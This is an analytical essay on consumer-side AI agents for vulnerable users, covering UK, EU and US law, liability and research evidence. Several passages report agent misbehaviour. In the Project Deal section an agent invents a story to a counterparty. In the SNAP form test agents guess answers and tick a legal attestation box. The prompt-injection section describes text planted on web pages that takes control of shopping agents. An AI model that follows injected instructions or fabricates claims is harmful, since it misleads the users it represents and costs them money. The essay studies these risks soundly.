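British consumer law applies whatever technology a company uses, though no statute has been written for AI agents. In *Agentic AI and consumers*, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) names an agent that is not a "faithful servant" as one of the main risks. It says an agent is likely to break the law if it steers, pressures or misleads people in ways that harm their economic interests. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide such cases itself and fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the CMA expects companies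 to correct a faulty agent promptly, particularly if the agent deals with vulnerable consumers. But the CMA has also said it doesn't think sweeping regulation of AI would be right for the UK.

Courts may already impose a duty of loyalty in some cases. In August 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled that car dealers who arranged loans for customers and took commission from the lenders owed those customers no fiduciary duty, because everyone knew the dealers were there to sell cars. By that reasoning, a retailer's shopping assistant probably owes no such duty either. A company that promises to act only for the user is more likely to owe one, since fiduciary duties usually arise from such a promise, though its terms of service would no doubt try to disclaim the duty. Even without finding a fiduciary duty, the court ordered a lender to repay one customer, partly because the commission was so large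 and the customer hadn't known about it.

The regulators have stepped up their work on agents this autumn. On 30 October the four members of the DRCF issued a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing rules apply to personal agents. It made no new law. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the DRCF (2026) set out what its members expect from companies that launch these products. In a passage Loosemore quotes, the DRCF said that some firms had approached the regulators early but complained that engagement "has not been consistently early or open".

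The FCA followed on 24 November with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). It warned that companies may need its authorisation once their agents start moving money, arranging borrowing or making investment decisions, and that calling themselves technology providers won't exempt them (Stan, 2026, *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*). Some products will need authorisation at launch, and others may need it later as they change. Authorised firms must follow the Consumer Duty, which requires them to avoid causing foreseeable harm and to support customers in pursuing their financial objectives (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). Days later the FCA published examples of good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*).

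These rules would protect the widow if her agent arranged a loan, but energy tariffs are mostly outside the FCA's remit. Ofgem licenses suppliers, and in 2025 the government said it planned to have Ofgem regulate energy brokers and similar intermediaries too. Until that happens, the agent that chooses her tariff is subject mainly to general consumer law.

### EU law

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025, including those that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban on exploiting vulnerability applies if the system's objective or effect is to materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A provider therefore couldn't escape the ban by showing that nobody had planned the distortion.

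The ban's conditions are still hard to meet. An extra £22 a year is hardly significant harm to one person, even if a million people pay it. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a temporary economic situation such as heavy debt can count as a vulnerability, but loneliness does not because anyone may experience it. Bereavement may well be excluded too. A separate, more general ban covers manipulative techniques, but Busch considers it vague and untested on shopping agents.

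EU consumer law has no such threshold of significant harm, but its drafters assumed that a person makes the decision. Busch gives the example of the button a customer must press to acknowledge an obligation to pay. It is unclear whether an agent can validly press it, and an agent that deals directly with a seller's computer never encounters a button. Busch suggests "loyalty by design" obligations for providers and transparency about their commercial relationships. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026), a summary of the paper, adds that the rules should distinguish an agent inside a marketplace from an independent one.

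The next change may come from the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, whose narrow list of vulnerable groups fits the widow poorly. The new test would also cover any "specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). A recent bereavement could plausibly qualify.

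The proposal would also prohibit every trader with an online interface from designing it to deceive or manipulate people. For some infringements across the EU, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. But the proposed article on advertising omits a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, which was part of the option preferred in the Commission's own impact assessment. The ban on using profiling to set harmful personalised prices for vulnerable people would apply only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the person is vulnerable, so a provider could benefit from not finding out.

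The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act deals with AI agents that act on people's behalf, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for a digital rights group, thinks the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) say scholars still need to examine how well it would protect people who use agents. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would not apply until a year after they entered into force.

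### The American draft

Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI agents. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner published a draft of the AI AGENT Act. Under the draft, providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, and agents would be prohibited from benefiting themselves to the user's detriment. The Office of Senator Warner (2026) says that agents with access to people's email and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like" manner, and hopes the bill will help start-ups compete with the biggest technology companies. The bill was still a discussion draft in August, and Genasci Smith and colleagues considered its future in the Senate uncertain.

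For now, the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In 2024 it took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" for consumers, but the case concerned exaggerated claims about what the product could do. An agent that worked as advertised but put another party's interests ahead of the consumer's would be a harder case. Private lawsuits are unlikely to cover such cases, because people rarely discover that an agent has steered them and each person loses too little to sue over.

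### Who pays when the agent gets it wrong?

If the agent signs the widow up for a tariff she didn't want, the contract probably binds her. The law generally treats software as a tool of the person using it. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, recognises transactions by "electronic agents" and has rules for attributing their acts, as Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* explains. English courts would probably reach a similar result. She could cancel within 14 days if she noticed in time. After that, she would have to recover her loss from someone else:

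| What goes wrong | Where she would probably turn | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent follows her instructions but carelessly picks a worse tariff | The agent provider | Proving that it was careless |
| The agent pays more than her limit | Her bank, then the provider | Showing that she didn't authorise the payment |
| The supplier gives the agent a false exit fee | The supplier | Finding a record of what the agent read |
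| The provider steers her for a commission | The provider or a regulator | Finding out that it happened |

British law requires a company that supplies a service to consumers to use reasonable care and skill, and the company can't exclude this duty in its terms. If the agent is free, it is less clear that the consumer has a contract with the provider under which she can rely on this rule. A company also can't blame its own software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misled about a bereavement fare, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The law firm Baker McKenzie likewise concludes that accountability generally falls on the company and its people. But that chatbot was the seller's, and when a consumer's own agent makes the mistake, the seller may have done nothing wrong.

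British banks normally have to refund payments that the customer didn't authorise. If an agent spends £500 when its limit was £100, the payment is arguably unauthorised, but the bank could answer that the customer gave the agent access to her account. The FCA has asked firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by agents at all, and what liabilities they would take on if they did. Busch finds that EU consumer law offers little guidance on how to divide such losses. The American draft doesn't deal with them either, according to the law firm DWT (2026).

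From 9 December 2026, new EU rules will treat software as a product and make manufacturers liable for defects even without proof of carelessness. The rules cover injury and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss, so they won't help with a bad energy contract.

There is a good case for making the provider compensate the user first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The provider has the logs, can fix the error for everyone, and can spread the cost. If one switch in 200 goes wrong and costs the user £200, compensating every affected user adds £1 to the average cost of a switch. Without compensation, a user on a tight budget could lose several weeks' food money. Providers could fairly ask for an exception when a user had lied to the agent or ignored a clear warning, but it would need careful drafting because exhausted people are likely to click past warnings.

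## Can sellers and other agents exploit the user's agent?

Sellers can exploit an agent even if its provider is loyal to the user. The widow's agent reads pages that energy suppliers wrote, and it may soon have to bargain with agents that suppliers run. A misleading page can lead it to choose the wrong tariff, and a better negotiator can get it to accept a worse price. In both cases the agent is trying to serve the user and failing, which is different from being steered by its provider.

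### Advertisements that agents act on

In *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) built a working copy of an Austrian news site and filled it with banners, videos, cookie notices and subscription offers. They gave agents based on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash ten tasks and ran each task ten times per model.

One task was to look for a prize draw and enter the user, but entering the site's draw required buying a digital subscription. GPT-4o and Claude bought the subscription in all ten runs, and Gemini in seven. In the other three, Gemini failed to recognise the offer as a prize draw. The request included invented card details, which an agent might take as permission to pay. But a human assistant would surely have asked first, because few people expect to have to buy a subscription to enter a prize draw.

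The models didn't spend money at every opportunity. When the best article for a task was behind a paywall, they reported its headline or found a free article. They paid when the seller had made payment a condition of getting what the user wanted. A broadband company could exploit this by requiring customers to buy an extra to get the discount an agent was sent to claim.

In every trial, all three models rejected a cookie notice that used openly manipulative wording. But when an ordinary notice blocked the page, they accepted all the tracking in 28 of 30 trials, and none of them opened the settings to allow less. The agents also tended to stop at the first offer that roughly fitted the task, and missed a better offer one screen further down. Agents clicked on banners they had been ignoring after the researchers added descriptions that people couldn't see.

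The cost to the user depended on the model. Given three subscription tiers, Claude chose the cheapest in 24 of 30 cases, while Gemini chose the most expensive in 20 of 27.

All these models are long out of date, and some of the failures came from the software around them. In the same study, OpenAI's Operator refused to enter prize draws and paused for the user's confirmation before purchases, though pausing helps only if the user reads the request properly.

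### Product order and dark patterns

In the mock store where agents avoided products tagged "sponsored", Allouah and colleagues also found that the agents favoured products in the top row and products the store had endorsed. When the researchers used AI to make small changes to product descriptions, some products gained a lot of sales.

People also favour products at the top of a page, but their habits vary. An agent brings the same bias to all its users, so a seller who discovers it can profit from every one of them. But the provider can also fix the bias for all of them at once, for example by shuffling the products before the model compares them.

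Agents may also settle for the first seller that replies. In 2025, Gagan Bansal, Wenyue Hua and colleagues at Microsoft built a simulated market where customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. The customers' agents favoured the first offer so strongly that replying quickly could help a business 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality. An agent comparing energy tariffs should therefore collect all the offers before judging any.

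Greater ability may not protect agents from dark patterns. Phil Cuvin, Hao Zhu and Diyi Yang reported in late 2025 that dark patterns got agents to do what the designer wanted in over 70% of tasks, compared with 31% for people. Larger models were more susceptible, possibly because more capable agents are better at completing whatever steps a page sets out, including the one that adds insurance to the basket. But the people in the comparison were probably more alert than someone who has just come from a funeral, so an agent might still do no worse than the user it represents.

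### Text planted to take over an agent

A web page can also contain text written to take control of the agent, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. A language model receives both the user's request and the page as text, and it can mistake a sentence on the page for an instruction from the user. An outsider can plant such text in a review or an advertisement on an honest company's site, so checking who owns the site isn't enough.

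In Microsoft's simulated market, planted instructions got GPT-4o and two small open models to send all their payments to a dishonest business. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack. Developers have made progress since then. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that attacks on an early version of its browser agent succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. By November it had cut the rate to about 1% with a newer model. The tests differed, so the figures don't measure the improvement exactly, but it was clearly large. OpenAI has said that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will probably never go away completely.

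A 1% success rate could still affect many people. If one page in 1,000 contains an attack, 1% of attacks work, and an agent reads 5,000 pages a year, its user has about a 5% chance of falling victim each year. A spending cap enforced by ordinary code would limit the financial loss but wouldn't stop the agent from revealing private information, so an agent that is comparing tariffs shouldn't have access to the widow's notes about her grief or debts.

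### Project Deal

A seller can also do better than the user without deceiving anyone, by having a stronger agent. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with people's own belongings. In December 2025 the company ran a week-long market for 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each of them $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat system without consulting anyone, which Anthropic says is not how agents should work in the real world.

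Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know about this difference, or which version was real, until they had answered a survey. The real version was all-Opus, so nobody actually lost money by having the weaker agent. The agents in that version closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

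The simulated deals showed a clear advantage for Opus:

| | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Average fairness rating (4 is fair to both sides) | 4.05 for Opus, 4.06 for Haiku |

The median price was $12, so a difference of about $2.50 was about a fifth of a typical item's price. One person's broken folding bike sold to the same colleague for $65 when Opus handled the sale and $38 when Haiku did.

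Some of Anthropic's other figures need more caution. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model on the price of the same item, so much of it probably comes from differences in the items traded. The agents also chose their own deals, so even the estimates for the same item could be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

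Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. The nearly identical fairness ratings support this, and they are one reason to treat satisfaction as weak evidence that an agent benefits its user. The survey also asked people to rank their results from all four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results. But 28 people are too few to show that there was no difference. If 65% of people truly preferred their Opus results, a test of this size would miss it about 70% of the time. People were also comparing different collections of goods, and someone might reasonably prefer getting a book they wanted to getting a better price for an old lamp.

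The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, trading cheap second-hand goods with colleagues. One told his agent not to haggle because he wanted his co-workers to think he was nice. A debt collector is unlikely to restrain its agent for that reason. Anthropic acknowledges that the market wasn't especially competitive, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the gap would be between a household and a company.

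Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to how much it sold or what prices it got. If that holds elsewhere, people can't make up for a weak agent by giving it tougher instructions. However, Anthropic notes that a 2025 study by Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra found that results depended on people's instructions and on who they were. If so, someone who struggles to explain what they want could be at a disadvantage even with the best model.

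The agents also made mistakes that a person would probably have avoided. One bought its user the same model of snowboard he already owned. Another told a colleague's agent that it had been busy moving into a new home. If the widow's agent made up a story like that to win a discount, the supplier might hold her responsible for the lie.

### If poorer people have weaker agents

Better models usually cost more to run, so people on low incomes may end up with weaker agents, while large companies can afford the best ones. The people who can least afford to overpay would then get the worst prices, and might not know it.

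A weak agent can still be better than none. The widow wasn't going to haggle, so any discount her agent gets is a gain. Cheap models are also improving quickly, and this year's are often better than the best models of a year or two ago.

The reply is convincing for work that doesn't involve bargaining. If a tariff has a published price or a benefit has fixed rules, the agent only has to be good enough to find the right tariff or fill in the form correctly, even if someone else has a better agent. In a negotiation over a broadband renewal or a debt settlement, the gap between the two sides' agents matters, and it can persist even as both improve.

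Agents could also change the prices they bargain over. Suppose a broadband company used to charge everyone £40 a month. Once it expects agents to haggle, it raises its list price to £48. A strong agent gets this down to £36 and a weak one to £43. A customer with the weak agent pays £5 a month less than she would without one, but £3 more than she did before anyone had an agent. Competition might stop the company from raising its list price. If it doesn't, it can make sense for each customer to get an agent, even though some would have been better off if nobody had one.

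A weak agent can also be worse than no agent. Someone without one might never have heard of the prize draw in the advertising experiment, and so would not have paid to enter it. Published prices for essential services would protect users of weak agents better than a subsidy for stronger agents, because the company could always buy a stronger agent too.

### The banks' warning

In September 2026 six banks, including NatWest and Bank of America, warned that shopping agents could increase the risk of scams, fraud and privacy breaches. They said agents might ask for card details and type them straight into websites, or lead people to payment methods with weaker protection, according to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). The banks also said customers were keen on the technology but didn't know whom to turn to if something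 went wrong.

The concern about card details is well founded, because an agent fooled by a convincing fake shop can give a user's card number to a criminal, and can repeat the mistake for thousands of users before anyone notices. Banks face a related problem. Hale (2026) reported in October that US banks had detected unvetted AI agents accessing customers' accounts. Some of those agents may well have been working for the account holders, but a bank can't easily tell a customer's agent from a thief's.

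Bain's *How card issuers and banks can avoid being shut out* says that AI agents threaten the profits that banks and card issuers make from online shopping, so the banks would benefit from rules that keep payments on bank cards. Their warning may still be right, and several of their proposals would help users however they paid. For example, PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) describes their proposal for an auditable record of what the customer asked the agent to do. The widow could use this record to show that a payment went over her limit.

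The banks also want companies to disclose when an agent is involved in a transaction. This would help a bank spot fraud, but it could also help a seller exploit the agent unless the disclosure goes only to the bank. A seller that knows it is dealing with an agent can show the agent a different page, and if it can tell which model the agent uses, it can tailor the page to that model's weaknesses.

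### Can sellers block consumers' agents?

Sellers can also refuse to deal with the agent at all. Amazon went to court in the United States to block the shopping agent of Perplexity, an AI search company. In March 2026 a judge temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's store, but an appeals court overturned that order in August, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026). The appeals court thought Amazon was unlikely to win its claim that the agent had "accessed" its servers in breach of computer hacking laws, as Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports. The court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, is the one accessing the site, according to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026). It also said the ban "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's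 *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's agent "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The dispute continues, and on 21 September Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon had accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also blocked Meta's agent, Muse, which 10 million Americans downloaded in 40 days, according to Birch (2026) in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*.

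The August ruling is therefore of limited use to consumers. It lifted a temporary ban and dealt with one legal claim, but it didn't order Amazon to let agents in, so Amazon can still try to block them by technical means. The ruling also has no force in Britain, where the widow lives.

Sellers have some good reasons to block agents. An agent can order the wrong thing and leave the seller to handle the return, and a shop that can't identify an agent may be unable to tell whether a customer sent it. But a seller can use the same arguments to avoid comparison with its competitors. Blocking agents might harm people in vulnerable circumstances most when they try to leave a contract. If a company lets agents sign people up but makes customers cancel in person, the people who most need an agent will find it hardest to leave.

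British banking offers a possible compromise. Since 2018, customers have been able to let an authorised company see their payment accounts or make payments from them, and the bank can't refuse just because it would rather they used its own app. The company has to identify itself, so the customer doesn't have to share a password. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to create similar schemes for sharing customer data in other markets, including energy. Under such a scheme, the widow's agent could fetch a year of electricity usage data without logging in as her husband, though the supplier would still have to put the account in her name first.

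## What evidence would show that users benefit?

The most convincing evidence would come from a trial that gave some people an agent, gave similar people either nothing extra or a human adviser, and followed everyone for more than a year. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published results from such a trial with vulnerable consumers, though a few related trials have begun. The available evidence comes from benchmarks, surveys, logs and experiments on similar AI help. Some of it shows that people can use a capable AI system and end up no better off.

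### Better off than what?

The widow benefits from her agent only if she ends up better off than she would have been without it. A provider's own figures may not measure this. Pine AI's *Lower your bills*, a page advertising an agent that negotiates phone, television and internet bills, gives a 93% success rate and an average of 270 minutes saved. The page has no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of those customers would have got the same discount by ringing up and threatening to leave.

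Comparing people before and after they get an agent is especially misleading here, because people tend to look for help when things are at their worst. Suppose a group of widows rate their stress at 8 out of 10 when they sign up and at 5 after six months. If similar widows without an agent went from 8 to 5.5 in the same period, the agent accounts for only half a point of the improvement.

For the question of whether users end up better off, I would rank the evidence like this, from strongest to weakest:

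| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised field trial | Whether people end up better off on average | Rare harms, and anything that happens after it ends |
| Experiment with invented cases | How well people and AI do together | How people behave when the money is theirs |
| Usage logs | What people ask for and where they give up | What would have happened without the agent |
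| Simulated users | Whether the agent asks the right questions | How a tired or confused person answers them |
| Benchmarks | Whether the agent knows the rules | Whether the user gets anything out of that knowledge |
| Satisfaction surveys | How people feel about the agent | Mistakes and steering they haven't noticed |

Surveys rank last because they can mislead. Most people in the GPT-4o experiment found an assistant with a secret goal helpful, and in Project Deal people with the weaker agent rated their deals as fair as everyone else did. A survey is still the obvious way to find out whether someone feels in control. Logs would rank higher if researchers could match them to bills and bank records for people with and without the agent. Benchmarks are more useful for ruling out an agent than for showing that it helps, because an agent that gets the benefit rules wrong in a test will probably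 get them wrong for the widow too.

The British government gives similar advice. Its AI unit, i.AI, first tests a tool's answers, then interviews users, and aims for randomised trials or close substitutes once the tool is more developed, according to *i.AI's approach to evaluation*. *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* tells evaluators to look for a workable experiment before settling for another method.

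### Simulated claimants and real patients

Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests models on SNAP, the American food-benefit programme. It has 459 scenarios with marking schemes that policy experts checked, and an AI system plays the claimant. Claude Opus 5 had the best score in October 2026, at just under 77%. In the original study, published in June, models averaged 28% when they had to answer immediately from memory. As with the widow's tariff, asking questions helped far more than looking things up. The average rose to 53% when models could question the claimant, compared with 33% when they could search the web and 58% when they could do both.

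A simulated claimant answers every question, but a real one may not know what counts as income, or may give up after the third. A randomised study from Oxford by Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, shows how much this can matter. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some people used one of three chatbots, and the others used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

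When the chatbots received the cases directly, they named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People using the same chatbots did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people without one. The chatbots alone chose the right kind of care 56% of the time, compared with under 45% for people using them. People left out important symptoms and sometimes missed the right answer when the chatbot gave it. Simulated patients did better than the real participants, so a test with simulated users would have missed much of the problem.

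The chatbots were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024. Newer models ask more questions, so a repeat would probably find a smaller gap. I doubt the gap would vanish, because part of the failure came from what people told the chatbots and what they took from the answers, and better medical knowledge doesn't fix that. The illnesses were also imaginary, and someone in real pain might describe it more or less fully.

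A consumer-side agent could avoid some of this because it can act on the right answer without waiting for the user to pick it out, though it would act just as readily on a wrong one.

### AI help with benefits claims

Much of the research on AI help with benefits is about the people who advise claimants. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) asked 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits to answer 45 difficult questions each about SNAP. Those without help got 49% right. The others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%. This also means the results won't date as quickly as those of a study tied to one model.

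The best chatbots, which were right at least 96% of the time, raised caseworkers' accuracy to 76%. Even the worst group of chatbots raised it to 57%. But wrong suggestions cut accuracy by two-thirds on questions that caseworkers found easy unaided. Many caseworkers also ignored good advice. On the hardest questions, those whose chatbot was always right scored only 65%, compared with 22% unaided. So caseworkers with an average of four years' experience had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones, and the widow would presumably find it harder.

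The same project put a real chatbot into offices for 14 weeks. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues report that about 65% of caseworkers with access used it, averaging 14 prompts each, and that use fell over time. They couldn't establish whether it reduced the strain of the work, because the pilot had 61 caseworkers and few replied to the final survey. The pilot also didn't show whether clients received more money.

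Citizens Advice offices in the north of England helped develop Caddy, an assistant that drafts answers for advisers. A supervisor checks each draft before an adviser uses it. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports that advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely as a control group to say they felt confident, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem. The control group makes this better evidence than most pilots provide. But the advisers were judging their own work, so the results don't show whether their advice was right.

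*Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?* describes an informal test of agents that fill in the form themselves, run by Propel, a company that makes an app for people on food benefits. Staff asked ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork to complete applications in California and Florida for an invented woman whose phone number had too many digits. Both agents cut the number to its first ten digits, Claude after noticing the error. Both guessed at answers that could affect her eligibility, and both ticked a box to say that she had read a legal statement. Neither finished the form within an hour without help. Claude did spot that her bank balance didn't match her statement, which a tired applicant could easily miss. The test had no real applicants and Propel doesn't present it as a proper evaluation, but someone could lose a benefit because of an error as small as a wrong phone number.

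### When the average hides the losers

In a field experiment in Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some small business owners advice from an AI assistant over WhatsApp. The assistant used GPT-4, which is now more than three years old. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) notes that the assistant had no significant effect on revenue or profit on average. But according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), revenue rose by about 15% for owners whose businesses were already doing well and fell by about 8% for those who were doing badly.

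Both groups had the same assistant, but the weaker owners tended to follow generic advice, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which cost them money when the advice didn't suit the business. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) adds that the stronger owners were more likely to act on advice specific to their business. Findings about Kenyan shopkeepers may not apply to bereaved consumers in Britain, partly because choosing a tariff takes less judgment than running a shop. Still, an exhausted person might accept advice that a rested one would reject.

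*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes online retail experiments in which AI features helped buyers with less experience of the platform more than regular buyers. I would give this less weight as evidence that users benefit, because the experiments were about sales, and people can buy more without being better off.

Digital help can also harm one group without changing the overall result. Researchers in Arizona gave tenants facing eviction a link to a website that would look up their case, suggest defences and fill in their court forms. The link made no difference overall, but Hispanic tenants who received it were more likely to end up with an eviction order, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants*. The website was a self-help tool, not an AI agent, but an agent might well offer the same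 services. With several subgroups to compare, one bad result could be chance. Researchers testing agents should therefore name the groups they are interested in before anyone sees the data.

### Popular isn't the same as useful

*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) reports that 641 people asked the UK government's assistant 2,670 questions during a four-week test in an app. In other tests, the team used diaries, surveys and timed tasks. These methods are a sensible way to find out what confuses people, but they can't show whether someone who asked about a benefit went on to receive it.

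More people in American courts are using AI to bring lawsuits without a lawyer, but MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that their results have hardly changed. Judges dismissed about 60% of such cases before AI tools became common and have dismissed 63% since, and people who represent themselves still win fewer than 1%. AI may still help them, because if it brings in people who would otherwise never have sued, the same success rate means that more people win something. But a provider that reported only the number of claims its agent had filed would leave out the important part, which is how those claims turned out.

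The same caution applies to *How generative AI companions alleviate situational vulnerability and enhance consumer well-being* (2026), for which Gamal Elkattan, Ekroos and colleagues collected 521,651 app reviews and Reddit posts about Replika, Character.AI and three similar apps. They trained a language model to find those that mentioned loneliness, anxiety, depression or a crisis, and it flagged 4,125, or under 1%. They conclude from these that companions can meaningfully reduce vulnerability, helped by coping advice, humour and an emotional bond.

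The reviews are useful for learning what users value and what annoys them, such as the app forgetting past conversations, but they are weak evidence that anyone got better. The study counts a user as helped if the review contains words like "reduced my anxiety", which only describe how the user felt when writing it. Someone who became more isolated may have deleted the app without leaving a review, and the study had no comparison group of people without a companion app. Talking to a lonely person is also very different from sorting out her gas bill, so the findings may not apply to agents that do such tasks.

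### Trials that have started

The closest thing to a field trial of a consumer-side agent is a study by Christopher Neilson and Seth Zimmerman in New Haven, Connecticut. *Reducing Frictions in Access to Childcare* (2026), its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, describes families who applied for a public pre-school place and didn't get one. These families then have to navigate several childcare subsidies, each with its own rules. *Reducing Frictions in Access to ChildCare*, the page published by the study's funder, J-PAL, says this may be hardest for families who have low incomes or don't speak English.

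Half the families receive the usual information. The other half also get a chatbot in English and Spanish, and an agent that can check whether they qualify, prepare and submit applications, and send emails. The agent acts only with a parent's permission and under human supervision. The researchers planned to run the study in April and May 2026, then compare how many families in each half applied for childcare, received a subsidy and enrolled a child. No results seem to be available yet.

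This design is much better than a pilot without a control group, and it measures what families get instead of what they think of the software. But it can't separate the agent's effect from the chatbot's, and nobody is assigned to a human adviser. Its main outcomes don't include mistakes or any measure of autonomy. The trial may also be too small. The entry gives both 1,000 and 2,000 as the number of families. According to its calculation, a trial with 1,000 could reliably detect a rise of about nine percentage points in the share with childcare, from 54%. If the agent raised the share by five points, which would matter a lot to those families, the trial probably wouldn't detect it.

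In the UK, the Centre for Homelessness Impact is running a randomised trial of a chatbot that gives housing advice and drafts letters to landlords and councils. The trial will measure whether fewer users reach the point where a council has a legal duty to help them with homelessness. This is a good outcome to measure because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the chatbot. But a tool that drafts letters for users to send themselves is only partly an agent. A government assistant for job seekers, which Anthropic announced in January 2026, will also start by giving advice.

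### Can a benchmark measure support for autonomy?

None of these trials sets out to learn whether people run their own lives better or worse afterwards. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, try to measure something related, namely whether an AI assistant's replies support human agency. They define this as a person's capacity to wilfully shape their future by acting in their environment. They chose six behaviours and had GPT-4.1 write 500 messages from imaginary users to test each one. Another model, o3, marked each reply out of ten, taking off points for specific faults. These are the average scores across 25 models:

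| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out something essential | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, above money | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false fact in a long paragraph | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39% |
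| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a close personal or professional relationship | 33% |

The models are all more than a year old, and the averages include some that were already old then. On clarifying questions, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored between 62% and 81%, while 12 older models scored under 10%. But newer models didn't always score higher. On social boundaries, Claude 3.5 models scored around 90%, and Claude 4 models scored 12% to 24%. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall, but were the worst at leaving people's unusual values alone.

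To check the marking, the researchers asked 468 people to rate some of the same replies. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, o3's agreement with the average human rating was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. So the AI marker did fairly well, but people disagree a great deal about what supports a person's agency.

Some of the standards are debatable for vulnerable users. In the test on important decisions, the imaginary user often gives a reason for handing the decision over, such as stress, and the assistant loses points if it decides for the user. The penalty is usually wise, but many of the American parents in the intensive care study were angry at having to choose, and some people in distress may want a firm recommendation. Sturgeon and colleagues themselves say that developers shouldn't treat the scores as targets.

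The benchmark also scores only one reply at a time. An agent could get a perfect score and still leave cheaper tariffs off a shortlist, or take over more of someone's decisions each month. Ding and colleagues argue for following people over time, which requires real users, and for measuring whether they keep abilities such as understanding and judgment as well as whether the agent finished the task.

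### An adequate trial

The trial should recruit people while they are in vulnerable circumstances: recently bereaved, behind with bills, newly ill, or struggling with complicated letters. Advice charities, hospitals and energy suppliers could invite them by post and phone. Recruiting through an app will miss many of the people the trial is meant to study.

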